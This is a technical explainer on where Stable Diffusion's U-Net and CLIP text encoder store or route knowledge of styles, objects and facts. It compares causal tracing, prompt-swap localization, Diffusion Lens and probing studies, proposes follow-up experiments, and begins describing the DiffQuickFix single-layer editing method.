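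The U-Net reads the prompt only through its cross-attention layers, so Basu and colleagues were surprised to find that these layers were not causally important. The paper's introduction states the finding without exceptions, but the map contains one, the mid-block layer for action, so a fair summary is that the cross-attention layers are mostly not causal. The evidence for that exception comes from the smallest and least varied set of captions.

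A year later, the reverse test in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, which swaps the prompt in a few layers of a clean run, gave cross-attention a much larger role. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues used it in a search method called LocoGen. To find the layers that control Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method runs as follows:

1. Choose two adjacent cross-attention layers. There are 15 such pairs among the 16 layers.
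2. Generate pictures in which these two layers receive the text vectors for "a painting", while the other 14 receive those for "a house in the style of Van Gogh".
3. Measure the CLIP-Score between the pictures and the original prompt, and average it over a set of prompts.
4. Repeat for every pair and keep the one with the lowest average, since a low score suggests that the style has gone.

For objects, the replacement prompt is more generic, such as "dog" for Snoopy, or names something else. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, the replacement is the up-to-date answer, and the search is for the pair that scores highest with that answer.

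Two layers were enough in Stable Diffusion 1.5. When Basu, Rezaei and colleagues varied the number of layers for style, using more than two did not noticeably lower the CLIP-Score further. The best pair started at layer 8 for style and at layer 6 for objects and facts.

They also asked five people to rate the changes from 1 (not changed at all) to 5 (completely changed). Their main figure, 92.58%, is the share of ratings above 1, which includes faint changes. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, 96% of the ratings were above 1, but only 58% were 4 or 5, and 33% were 5. Style was the hardest attribute to remove completely, and swapping the prompt in two layers often only weakens it. Across the four models in the study, 14% of the ratings for style were a 5, compared with 39% for objects and 59% for facts.

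It is unclear which layers "6" and "8" refer to. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues count nine layers from layer 8 to the last of the 16, which fits numbering that starts at 1. Layers 6 and 7 would then be the last cross-attention layer in the down-blocks and the one in the mid-block, and layers 8 and 9 would be the first two in the up-blocks. But a list in their appendix numbers each layer's key and value matrices separately, from 0 to 31, and number 8 on that list is in the third down-block.

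If the numbering starts at 1, the two methods give different results for the mid-block cross-attention layer. It was not causal for objects in tracing, but it belongs to the pair of layers that controls them in the prompt-swap test.

### How both results can be true

Tracing tests whether one layer is enough to restore an attribute, while the prompt swap tests whether the attribute remains when a few layers receive a different prompt. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues say that tracing measures an indirect effect and the prompt swap a direct one. By Pearl's definitions, though, the prompt swap also measures an indirect effect, with the original prompt as the baseline and the replacement as the treatment.

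The following explanation is inferred from the architecture and is not a finding of either study. When tracing restores one cross-attention layer, the other 15 still receive a corrupted prompt and move the image away from Van Gogh's style at every step, so the one clean layer may have too little influence to restore the style. In the prompt swap, 14 layers receive the right prompt, but the style can still disappear if the other two supplied an important share of it.

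Suppose that each cross-attention layer contributes part of a "Van Gogh signal" and the style becomes visible when the total reaches 0.6. Layers 8 and 9 contribute 0.25 each, and the other 14 share the remaining 0.5 equally. With these invented numbers, the results would be:

| Intervention | Total signal | Style visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1.00 | Yes |
| Corrupted run with layer 8 restored | 0.25 | No |
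| Clean run with layer 8 changed | 0.75 | Yes |
| Clean run with layers 8 and 9 changed | 0.50 | No |
| Clean run with two other layers changed | 0.93 | Yes |

No single cross-attention layer would count as causal in a trace, though changing one particular pair would remove the style. The layers of a real U-Net do not add up this neatly, but the example shows that both results can occur without knowledge being stored elsewhere. Restoring layers 8 and 9 together in a corrupted run could test this idea. With the numbers above, the signal would reach only 0.5 and the style would stay lost.

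The same reasoning explains how a ResNet layer can succeed where a cross-attention layer fails. Cross-attention layers add the prompt's content to the running representation, and later layers pass it along. Copying the whole representation from the clean run brings in what several cross-attention layers added, along with whatever the clean latent already contained.

Some of the disagreement could also come from the kind of corruption, since tracing used noisy embeddings and the prompt swap used an ordinary phrase.

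Adding a style may require more layers than removing one. *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026) describes a method that copies the style of a reference picture in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by feeding the picture into all 16 cross-attention layers, at full strength in 11 and at 0.05 in the other five. These strengths were chosen to give good results, so they do not establish that a style needs 11 layers.

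### Attention layers in studies from 2026

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked inside the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each attention head has a value matrix and an output matrix, whose product $W_{OV}$ converts text vectors into changes to the image representation. They split this product into separate components by singular value decomposition:

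$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Component $i$ detects the direction $u_i$ in a text vector and writes the direction $v_i$ into the image, with strength $\sigma_i$. To find the components for Van Gogh, Bae and colleagues compared a prompt such as "a mountain" with "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They averaged the token vectors of each prompt into $\bar c_{\text{base}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{concept}}$, and scored each component by the size of

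$$\sigma_i\big(\langle \bar c_{\text{concept}}, u_i\rangle - \langle \bar c_{\text{base}}, u_i\rangle\big)$$

They then ranked the components of all heads together. Zeroing the top 15–20% removed the concept from the picture, but zeroing more than 30% could harm the whole picture. When they kept only the top components for an artist and zeroed the rest, the model drew the stylistic patterns without the scene.

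Cross-attention is not a minor part of the U-Net in these experiments. The components for a concept are spread over many heads, which fits the idea that no single cross-attention layer is enough. Related styles, such as Van Gogh's and Monet's, share some components.

Individual heads also respond differently to particular words. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) removed one word at a time from a prompt while keeping the seed fixed, and measured how each head's use of the tokens changed. They reported that heads specialize and that the patterns vary over the denoising steps.

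Self-attention appears to matter more when the prompt leaves a detail unspecified. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a separate classifier to label the gender, age or race of the person in each image. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict the label from the activations after each attention layer. For gender, probes after self-attention were generally more accurate than probes after cross-attention, and both were most accurate around the mid-block.

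An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it, so Zaleska and colleagues also changed the activations. They added a vector that pushed each picture towards a randomly chosen group, once after self-attention and once after cross-attention in the same blocks. In a separate comparison, they fine-tuned the weights of one layer type or the other. The scores below measure the distance between the mix of people in the pictures and a target mix, so lower scores are better.

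| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Activations changed after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Activations changed after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Cross-attention fine-tuned | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Self-attention fine-tuned | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Changing the activations worked better after self-attention than after cross-attention for all three attributes, with similar image quality for gender and age and somewhat worse quality for race. Fine-tuning worked better on self-attention for gender, but on cross-attention for age and race.

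Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the random starting noise contains independent cues, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, and that self-attention combines them into a consistent person. Cross-attention contributes little to the choice of gender, because the prompt "a photo of a person" does not specify one.

This is compatible with the prompt-swap test, where the prompt named the style or object. Zaleska and colleagues found signs that the U-Net's internal activity differs depending on whether the prompt names an attribute or leaves it out. They trained probes to classify whether a picture of a man, for example, came from the prompt "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a person". Accuracy on new pictures ranged from 57% for sad people to 89% for younger people, compared with 50% for guessing.

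## What does tracing find in the text encoder?

Basu and colleagues restored each of the 24 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP text encoder, and only restoring the first self-attention layer, at the last subject token, made the picture follow the caption again. This causal state was the same for objects, style, color and action, whereas the U-Net's causal states varied with the attribute.

### One layer out of 24

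The paper's examples include "A photo of a sandwich in the room" and "A deer running". Adding noise to the attribute word (presumably "running" in the second caption) produces a picture that no longer matches the caption. Copying in the clean output of the first self-attention layer at that word restores the match.

The same test fails at self-attention layers 4 and 5, which are in the fifth and sixth of the 12 blocks because the numbering starts at zero. Basu and colleagues say that the success and the failures each hold in a majority of cases.

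Basu's slides show results for different tokens as well as different layers. For "Photo of a bottle in a room", restoring the first self-attention layer at "bottle" brings the bottle back. The slides mark no other token as causal, not even "room", which comes later in the caption and can attend to "bottle". Restoring self-attention layer 8 does not bring the bottle back at any token shown.

There is less evidence for the MLPs. The only failed restorations that Basu and colleagues name are of self-attention layers. Their chart shows CLIP-Scores as shading without printed values, so readers can't tell how far the best MLP fell short. This matters because the contrast with GPT models depends on the middle MLPs.

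The rule for setting the cut-off also makes it easier to find only one causal layer. The cut-off is the lowest average among the layers that people approved on all 10 validation prompts. If Basu and colleagues applied this rule to the text encoder separately, and only one layer passed, the cut-off was that layer's own average. A second layer that worked on nine of the 10 prompts would have failed the human check. To count as causal on the full set of captions, it would then have had to score about as well as the first. The finding of "only one causal state" is therefore compatible with a second layer that often works.

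### What the restored run contains

For the last subject token $s$, the first block of the restored run computes

$$\tilde h_s^{(1)} = \tilde h_s^{(0)} + a_s^{(1)} + m\big(\tilde h_s^{(0)} + a_s^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $\tilde h_s^{(0)}$ is the noisy embedding, which remains in the sum; $a_s^{(1)}$ is the clean attention output copied from the first run; and $m$ is the block's MLP.

In the sandwich caption, the words before "sandwich" are clean in both runs, so the clean and corrupted attention outputs at "sandwich" differ only because of how the layer processes that word itself. Copying the clean output gives the encoder a transformed version of the clean word alongside the noisy one. For "van gogh", the copied vector also includes information that attention at "gogh" took from the clean embedding of "van".

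The position of "van" is still fully corrupted when it reaches the U-Net, because it comes before "gogh" and causal attention prevents it from attending to the restored vector. The 69 positions after "gogh" are also corrupted at first, because they attend to the noisy embeddings in the first self-attention layer. They can attend to the partly repaired vector at "gogh" only from the second block onwards.

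Corrupting the token "van" may do little harm. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker et al., 2025) tested which of a name's tokens an image generator needs. It kept the text encoder's output for selected tokens, replaced all the others with vectors from a sequence of pure padding, and used a vision-language model to check the pictures. In FLUX-schnell, a newer generator with a different text encoder, one or two tokens were usually enough to draw the whole item. For "pelican", which the tokenizer splits into "pe", "lic" and "an", only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican. When the original picture matched its prompt, removing the unneeded tokens left it correct at least 98% of the time. However, padding vectors are a less disruptive replacement than noise.

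The paper's description of the trace is slightly ambiguous. The formula specifies a layer but no token, and one sentence places the tracing at the level of "hidden states", which often means the whole residual stream. The finding of a single causal state is evidence against that reading. Suppose the trace copied the whole stream at "gogh" just after the first self-attention layer. The next MLP processes each token separately, so it would receive a clean input and produce a clean output at that token. Restoring the stream just after that MLP would then give exactly the same picture, so there would be at least two causal states. A single causal state only makes sense if the trace copies the output of one layer. Readers can check this directly in the released code.

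### How this differs from GPT models

| | GPT-2 XL | CLIP text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Last subject token, and the prompt's last token in late layers | Last subject token |
| Depth at the last subject token | Around layer 15 of 48 | Block 1 of 12 |
| Layer type at that token | Mainly MLPs | Self-attention |
| Layers restored at once, when comparing types | 10 | 1 |
| What the experimenters score | Probability of one next word | CLIP-Score of a finished picture |
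| Where the output comes from | The vector at the last position | All 77 vectors |

The causal state is at the last subject token in both networks, which makes sense because that is the first position that can attend to the whole name. Its depth differs considerably, even relative to each network's number of layers. The other network's layer 15 of 48 corresponds to about block 4 of 12, while the CLIP encoder's causal state is in block 1.

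*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reported a strong early attention effect in GPT-J too, so CLIP stands out mostly because it lacks a second peak in the middle MLPs. The number of layers restored at once could affect whether such a peak appears. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of tracing in language models, researchers usually restore a set of adjacent layers. The study uses five by default.

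Restoring single MLPs did little even in GPT-2 XL, so Basu and colleagues could have missed a joint contribution from several MLPs. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's depth, which in CLIP would be two or three neighbouring MLPs. If restoring those together at the last subject token still failed, the contrast with GPT would be much more convincing.

The outputs are also used differently. GPT predicts the next word from the last position, so information about the Space Needle has to reach that position from the subject. Meng and colleagues were unsurprised to find strong effects there in late layers. The CLIP encoder has no such bottleneck, because the U-Net can read the vector at "gogh" directly, as well as any copies of its information at later positions. A successful restoration therefore doesn't show which of these vectors the U-Net used, and a restoration in the last block can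 repair only one of them.

### Diffusion Lens

A different method gives a picture of the encoder that at first looks hard to reconcile with a single early state. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, stopped the text encoder partway and generated images from whatever it had computed so far. In their notation, the image for block $l$ is

$$I = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(\mathbf h^{l})\big)$$

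where $\mathbf h^{l}$ is the whole hidden state after that block, at every token including padding, $\mathrm{ln}_f$ is the encoder's final normalization layer, and $\mathrm{Diff}$ is the image generator. The method needs no extra training. The normalization step is essential, because images generated without it were meaningless.

They applied this to every fourth layer of two models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP-type encoder, and DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 language model. People and GPT-4V answered roughly 66,560 questions about the pictures, such as whether a named object appeared. The main analysis covers prompts that gave a correct picture with the full encoder.

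Most of the published detail concerns DeepFloyd. Single objects emerged between layers 4 and 16, objects with a color between 16 and 20, and pairs of colored objects between 20 and 24. Before the correct image emerged, its parts were often present but wrongly arranged. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced clouds as frosting, and only the last layer produced a cake on a cloud.

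Rarity also affected when a concept appeared. Common animals such as the kangaroo could appear by layer 8, while uncommon ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers. Celebrities emerged gradually, from general features to specific ones, and their faces became recognizable only in the final layers. Toker and colleagues concluded that retrieval is gradual and that some knowledge is distributed across layers. They contrasted this with Meng and colleagues' account, in which knowledge is localized.

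In the CLIP encoder, by contrast, the first layer to give a meaningful image for an animal prompt already gave something close to the final animal, and later layers mainly refined it. The strongest evidence for gradual retrieval therefore comes from T5. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports that causal tracing failed to find a localized state in DeepFloyd. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is the more direct comparison, and Basu and colleagues found the same causal state there as in version 1.4.

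Diffusion Lens is also limited because the image generator was trained on finished text vectors. A poor picture from an early layer could therefore mean that the information is missing or that it is in a form the generator cannot use.

### Why later layers can still be necessary

Tracing restores one early vector and runs all the remaining layers, while Diffusion Lens skips the remaining blocks. Restoring a vector at an early layer can therefore easily recover the image even when Diffusion Lens cannot generate it from that layer's output.

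In a hypothetical text encoder, the first self-attention layer feeds three later layers, each of which adds a third of the information about a sandwich. The U-Net draws the sandwich if it receives at least two thirds. In a corrupted run, restoring the first layer gives all three later layers a good input, so the U-Net draws the sandwich. Restoring just one of the later layers supplies only a third of the information, so the sandwich is still missing. Tracing would find a single causal state, even though removing any two of the later layers from a clean run would also remove the sandwich.

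The failures at layers 4, 5 and 8 are evidence against a simple chain, in which restoring any later layer would also work.

Such dependence occurs in GPT-2 XL, where the lowest layers had no effect once Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs. The equivalent experiment in CLIP would restore the first self-attention layer while holding the later MLPs at their corrupted outputs. Basu and colleagues do not report this experiment, so we don't know how much the later MLPs contribute to the recovery.

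The architecture explains some of what the later layers do. For the end token or the padding to carry a clean version of "gogh" again, self-attention in blocks 2 to 12 has to move it there. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that this transfer matters. They found that in encoders with causal attention, an item's most informative token is consistently its last, in line with the tracing result. But in SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, they found most of the meaning in a single summary token, and the words' own vectors were weak. The summary token must come at the end of the text, because the start token cannot attend to the prompt. An attribute may therefore enter through the last subject token but reach the image generator mainly through another token.

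*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen et al., 2026) replaced each token's output vector with an average over unrelated sentences that had the same word at the same position. The averages kept the word's identity and position but removed the rest of the prompt's context. Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models still produced pictures about as good and as faithful to the prompt as with the full vectors, even when the prompts involved counting or spatial relations. The image generators evidently inferred much of the sentence structure themselves, which complicates the question of what else the text encoder's later layers need to do.

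The encoder's later layers may still be necessary, because Spingarn and colleagues averaged vectors that had already passed through the whole encoder. The averaging also may not separate the parts of a name, since "gogh" rarely occurs without "van" before it. The three models also use transformers instead of a U-Net, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 may rely more on its encoder for context than they do.

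The captions in the tracing experiments were easy for the encoder. Most combine one object with one attribute, and in Diffusion Lens such simple prompts gave correct pictures at earlier blocks than other prompts did. A caption such as "a red dog and a white cat" would be a harder test, because restoring "red" is useful only if the color ends up on the dog. Applying Diffusion Lens to the restored run would show at which block the missing attribute becomes visible again, and so how much more processing the restored vector needs.

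## Why does the U-Net look distributed and the text encoder concentrated?

Causal tracing restored lost attributes from many layers of the U-Net but from only one layer of the text encoder. Basu and colleagues concluded that the two networks store knowledge differently, but the contrast could also come from the test, which does very different things to each.

The architecture suggests three possible explanations, and more than one could be true. The encoder's first self-attention layer comes immediately after the noise is added, its output may be large compared with the noisy word embedding, and restoring a U-Net layer copies far more activations than restoring a text-encoder layer does. Basu and colleagues did not test these inferences, but later experiments provide evidence about some of them.

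### Storage or a route

Basu and colleagues describe the U-Net layers that pass the test as components "where knowledge is stored", and they interpret the text encoder's causal state the same way. That would mean one self-attention layer holds knowledge about sandwiches, baroque painting, the color blue and running animals. The layer has about 2.4 million weights, roughly 2% of the text encoder's total.

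A layer can also pass the test without storing a word's visual content, because it lies on the route from the word to that content. The lookup table gives "sandwich" and "pizza" different embeddings before any layer runs. Noise hides which word the user typed, and the clean output of the first layer contains enough information to identify it again. A layer that merely put its input into a form that later layers can use would pass equally well for objects, styles, colors and actions.

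Tracing found the same state for all four attributes. A shared route would produce this, but the result doesn't rule out storage, since one layer could store many kinds of knowledge.

Such a layer might assemble names, which is how Meng and colleagues interpreted the early attention effect in some GPT models. This may be part of the explanation for "van gogh", but it can't be all of it, because "blue" and "sandwich" have the same causal state and are single words with nothing to assemble.

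The text encoder could be a route to knowledge stored in the U-Net, which would be consistent with how Basu and colleagues describe the system. They write that the model uses the prompt to pull relevant knowledge from the U-Net, and they acknowledge that a concept remains in the U-Net after they edit the text encoder to remove it. In one example, the edited model still produced Van Gogh's style for the prompt "Starry night painting", which doesn't contain his name.

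An experiment with an invented painter would distinguish the two readings. A researcher could make up a name, pair it with pictures in a new style, and train only the U-Net on them. Because the text encoder would be unchanged, its first self-attention layer could not have stored the new style. If tracing still found the same causal state for the invented name, the layer would be acting as a route to the style. If tracing found that state for Van Gogh but not for the invented name, storage would look more likely.

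### Next to the noise

The noise enters the text encoder once, at the word embeddings. Restoring the first self-attention layer repairs the subject's vector just after the noise enters, and the repaired vector then passes through the rest of the encoder. By the time a later layer runs, the subject's vector is a sum of many corrupted terms, and the noise has already spread to the tokens after the subject.

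Each block adds two terms to the residual stream, and other tokens can attend to a restored vector only in later blocks.

| Layer restored at the last subject token | Corrupted terms already in the sum | Later blocks in which other tokens can attend to it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention, block 1 | 1 | 11 |
| MLP, block 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Self-attention, block 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Self-attention, block 6 | 11 | 6 |
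| Self-attention, block 9 | 17 | 3 |
| Self-attention, block 12 | 23 | 0 |

The self-attention layers in blocks 5, 6 and 9 are the ones that failed in the published examples. Restoring one of them has to outweigh many more corrupted terms, and its effect has less opportunity to spread.

The corrupted prompt enters the U-Net again at every cross-attention layer, so late layers should show larger causal effects because of their position. The two maps roughly fit this, since the U-Net's causal states are densest in the up-blocks.

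### What the tokens after the subject contain

Part of the position argument depends on tokens after the subject affecting the picture. Chen and colleagues showed that these tokens can affect it, using 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog". They hid word vectors from the U-Net by zeroing the attention to them, then used an object detector to find the animals in each picture. They counted two animals as a blend when the detector's boxes for them overlapped by more than 90%. The method agreed with human labels for 81% of the images, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

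| Animals in the picture | Nothing masked | All five words masked | "a cat and" masked | "and a dog" masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 12.25% | 3.00% | 2.75% | 0.50% |
| One, plus a blend | 10.25% | 6.25% | 3.75% | 0.75% |
| Only the first | 46.00% | 33.25% | 3.00% | 89.00% |
| Only the second | 20.00% | 42.00% | 82.00% | 1.75% |
| Only a blend | 10.00% | 11.50% | 5.25% | 3.50% |
| Neither | 1.50% | 4.00% | 3.25% | 4.50% |

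At least one distinct animal still appeared in 84.5% of the images when all five words were masked, compared with 88.5% when nothing was masked. The U-Net must have got the information about the animals from the end and padding vectors.

The last two columns qualify this. When Chen and colleagues masked only "a cat and", the end and padding vectors presumably still contained both animals, yet 82% of the pictures showed only the dog. A word's own vector, when the U-Net can use it, seems to determine which animal appears. In a traced run, the U-Net might therefore get much of what it needs directly from the subject's repaired vector. The masking was also done after a normal run of the encoder, so it shows that later tokens usually receive the content, but not that they recover it after noise and a repair.

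Most of the content outside the words is probably in the end token. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, swapped the end-token vectors between 1,000 pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures tended to follow the prompt that supplied the end token, especially in shape. For pairs such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", the object matched the end token, but the picture also reflected some information from the words.

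The swap tested something different from the masking experiment with the cat and the dog, which may be why the results look opposite. In the masking experiment, the end token contained information about both animals, so it was consistent with whichever word remained. In the swap, the end token and the words contained conflicting information.

Kaplan and colleagues also found a dominant end token in SDXL-Turbo. When they kept only its vector, 62% of the pictures matched the prompt, compared with 73% when they used the full prompt. For 55% of the words and names they tested, none of the item's tokens was enough on its own for the model to draw it.

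The padding seems to matter less, at least in newer versions. In one test in *Padding Tone* (2025), Stable Diffusion 2 received the words of a prompt with padding vectors from an empty prompt. Across 5,000 images, the average CLIP-Score was nearly the same as with the original padding. Padding vectors from the real prompt, used without the words, scored almost as low as an empty prompt. *Padding Tone* treats CLIP's end token as a special case. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 behaves the same way, the end token caused most of the effect in the masking experiment.

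The position argument is stronger if the end token greatly influences the image, because a repair made later at the subject has fewer blocks left to carry it to the end token.

### What position leaves unexplained

The MLP in block 1 is a problem for this account. It has as many blocks after it as the first self-attention layer and only one more corrupted term before it, so if position alone mattered, restoring it should work nearly as well. Restoring the self-attention layer in block 2 should not be much worse. The effect should therefore decline gradually with depth, but Basu and colleagues report a single causal state. A cut-off can make a gradual decline look like a single causal state, so the average CLIP-Scores of the first four layers would help distinguish the two.

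Moving the noise would be a better test. A researcher could let the first four blocks run normally, add noise to the subject's vector after block 4, and then restore one later layer at a time. If restoring the self-attention layer in block 5 brings the picture back, the causal state has moved with the noise, and its usual place in block 1 has little to do with storage there. If the picture doesn't come back, the result is harder to interpret, because the first self-attention layer might pass on a word's identity more completely than later layers do.

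Another useful test would be to restore later layers at the subject and every token after it. If position explains the concentration, some of these restorations should succeed, because the end token would no longer have to collect the information from the subject. If the encoder could supply the attribute only at the first layer, restoring more tokens at a later layer shouldn't help much.

### How much the later layers contribute

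An early causal state would be easy to understand if the image generator needed little more than the words themselves. Spingarn and colleagues found something close to this in newer models when they removed each word's context but kept its identity and position. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures have the right objects, colors, numbers and positions, the results were:

| Model | Full text vectors | Vectors without context |
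|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 66.0 | 63.9 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 70.4 | 70.7 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 82.3 | 71.3 |

The CLIP text encoder starts by adding a position vector to each word embedding, so a word's identity and position are both available from the start. For models like the first two in the table, a repair that restores the right word in the right place might therefore be nearly all the image generator needs.

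But all three of these models generate images with transformers, and the result does not carry over to models with a U-Net. Spingarn and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge how often pictures made without context followed the prompt at least as well as ordinary ones. On DrawBench, another set of test prompts, the rate was 54–63% for the three transformer models, but only 4% for SDXL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which both use a U-Net.

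That failure is surprisingly complete, since the vectors still identified each word and should have let a U-Net draw at least some of the objects. The loss of the end token's vector may explain it. Spingarn and colleagues filled all positions after the words with vectors from an empty prompt. If those positions included the end token, they removed the vector that CLIP-based models rely on heavily. The collapse would then be due more to losing the summary of the prompt in that vector than to losing context within the words.

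A controlled comparison avoids some of this uncertainty. Spingarn and colleagues trained a small U-Net and a small transformer, each with about 30 million parameters, on 10,000 pictures of colored shapes with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". Both used the same unmodified T5 text encoder. Without context, the transformer did no worse than usual on 67.56% of comparisons, while the U-Net did so on 26.27%. So the U-Net depended more on the encoder's processing than the transformer did, though the pictures were only 32 pixels wide and the captions were all of one kind.

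Toker and colleagues found a different sign that CLIP's later layers are useful. When they applied Diffusion Lens to Stable Diffusion 2.1 with two-noun captions, the two objects appeared at different layers in over 80% of cases. The object named first in the caption usually appeared at the earlier layer.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the first self-attention layer is therefore more plausibly where a repair can enter the text encoder than where the encoding is already finished. Restoring this layer while holding the later MLPs at their corrupted outputs would help test this. Blocking the end token's attention to the subject would also help, by showing whether the repair has to pass through that token's summary.

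### The size of the first attention output

The relative lengths of the vectors that the encoder adds together could explain why restoring the first self-attention layer works but restoring the MLP right after it does not. This is a conjecture. When a trace restores the first attention output, the only corrupted vector added to it is the noisy word embedding. If the attention output is much longer than the noisy embedding, the sum points almost in the right direction despite the noise. Direction matters more than length because the encoder rescales each vector to a standard length before passing it to the next layer.

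Because of this rescaling, a noisy input can also produce an attention output of about the usual size but in the wrong direction. When a trace restores the MLP in block 1, this large, wrong output is still in the sum.

Suppose the clean embedding has length 1, the noise has length 3, and all the vectors are at right angles. The table shows the cosine similarity between the repaired and clean sums just after the restored layer, where 1 would be a perfect repair.

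| Length of the attention and MLP outputs | First self-attention restored | First MLP restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

If the outputs have ten times the norm of the embedding, restoring the attention output repairs the vector almost completely, while restoring the MLP output leaves it badly wrong. This would produce the sharp drop after the first layer, which position alone does not predict. If the outputs and the embedding have the same norm, neither restoration works well and the conjecture fails.

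The lengths and angles in this example are invented. Basu and colleagues do not report the size of the first attention output, the word embedding or the noise. Measuring them would take only a few runs of the text encoder and no image generation.

A follow-up could subtract the corrupted attention output while restoring the first MLP. If this restored the picture, the MLP would have failed before because the corrupted attention output outweighed its own, not because it lacked the information. Increasing the noise would also test this explanation, since the first self-attention layer should stop restoring the picture once the noisy embedding becomes longer than the layer's output.

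### Unequal interventions

The size of the intervention may be a major reason the U-Net has such a long list of causal states. A text-encoder trace copies only 768 numbers, once, whereas a U-Net trace copies a whole map at every step.

At the standard picture size, the second ResNet layer of the second down-block, which restored objects, outputs 640 numbers at each point of a 32 × 32 grid, or 655,360 numbers per step. Over 50 steps, a common setting, the trace copies about 33 million numbers, roughly 43,000 times as many as in the text encoder. Even the smallest maps in the U-Net, in the mid-block, have 81,920 numbers per step, more than all 77 text vectors combined.

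Many of these numbers are redundant, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in information. The kind of information matters more than the amount. A text vector is part of a description of the picture, whereas a U-Net map can contain a partly formed version of the picture.

Yi and colleagues found that this partly formed picture appears early. Over 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attention maps for individual words already showed the shapes of the objects after about 10 steps. The reason lies in how noise affects an image. The latent at step $t$ is a mixture of the finished latent $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

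$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the finished latent is present. In a typical image, broad shapes are stronger signals than fine textures. Random noise is spread evenly over coarse and fine patterns, so adding it drowns out the textures long before the shapes. Generation reverses this process, so the shapes emerge first.

The prompt has much less influence in the later steps. When Yi and colleagues removed it from those steps, the pictures changed little and computation fell by more than 25%. Guidance normally requires two passes through the U-Net per step, so saving 25% would mean dropping one pass in about half the steps.

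For much of a U-Net trace, the copied activations come from a picture whose main shapes are already in place, and the corrupted prompt can do little to change them. Several layers could each bring back the airplane without needing to store the concept, because each holds a version of the same half-finished airplane. This account also fits the finding that objects returned even when noise replaced the text in every later cross-attention layer.

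The size of the intervention alone can't explain why restoring some U-Net layers works and restoring others doesn't. Restoring the first cross-attention layer did not bring objects back, even though the trace copied all 1.3 million numbers in its map at every step. The content of a layer's output clearly matters too, and so does the type of intervention. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* found that changing the prompt in just two cross-attention layers could alter an attribute in a very similar U-Net.

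A more useful comparison would restore a U-Net layer only during the first few steps, before the shapes have formed. This might leave far fewer causal states. Copying the same number of values in both models would not be a fair comparison, because 768 values would cover little more than one point on the U-Net's 32 × 32 grid, and one clean point could hardly restore an airplane.

Copying activations from a clean run with different starting noise would separate the concept from the picture even more directly, because the airplane would be in a different place in each run. If restoring a layer brought back Van Gogh's style without moving the airplane in the corrupted run, that layer's activations would carry something general about the style. If the airplane moved too, the trace would mostly be copying a picture.

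The comparison also needs a larger intervention in the text encoder, such as restoring a layer's output at all 77 token positions. If many later layers then passed the test, the original trace's smaller intervention would explain part of the contrast between the two networks. If only the first self-attention layer still passed, unequal interventions could not explain why the text encoder looks so concentrated.

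## How does editing one layer change a concept, and how well does it work?

Basu and colleagues built an editing method, DiffQuickFix, on their finding that the text encoder has a single causal state. It rewrites one weight matrix in the encoder's first self-attention layer so that, for example, the encoder treats "Van Gogh" roughly as it treats "painting". The rest of the model, including the U-Net, stays the same. A formula gives the new matrix directly, so the method needs no images or training.

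The edit removes named styles and characters about as well as methods that retrain the U-Net for several minutes. But it only changes how the model maps certain words to a picture, so a prompt with different words can still produce the removed style or character.

### The input and the target

DiffQuickFix changes only one of the four weight matrices in the first self-attention layer. This is the output matrix, which turns the result of attention into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The other three matrices produce the queries, keys and values.

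To remove Van Gogh's style, Basu and colleagues pair the caption "Van Gogh" with the caption "Painting". The edit then takes four steps:

1. Run "Van Gogh" through the encoder as far as the first self-attention layer. At "gogh", the last subject token, each attention head takes a weighted average of the values at the start token, "van" and "gogh". Joining the averages from all the heads gives a vector $k$ of 768 numbers.
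2. Run "Painting" through the same layer and save the layer's output at "painting", using the original output matrix $W'$. This output is $v$.
3. Compute a new matrix $W$ that sends $k$ close to $v$ without straying far from $W'$.
4. Replace $W'$ with $W$ and use the model as usual.

Here $k$ is the input to the output matrix and $v$ is the output it should produce. They are not the keys and values of the attention formula.

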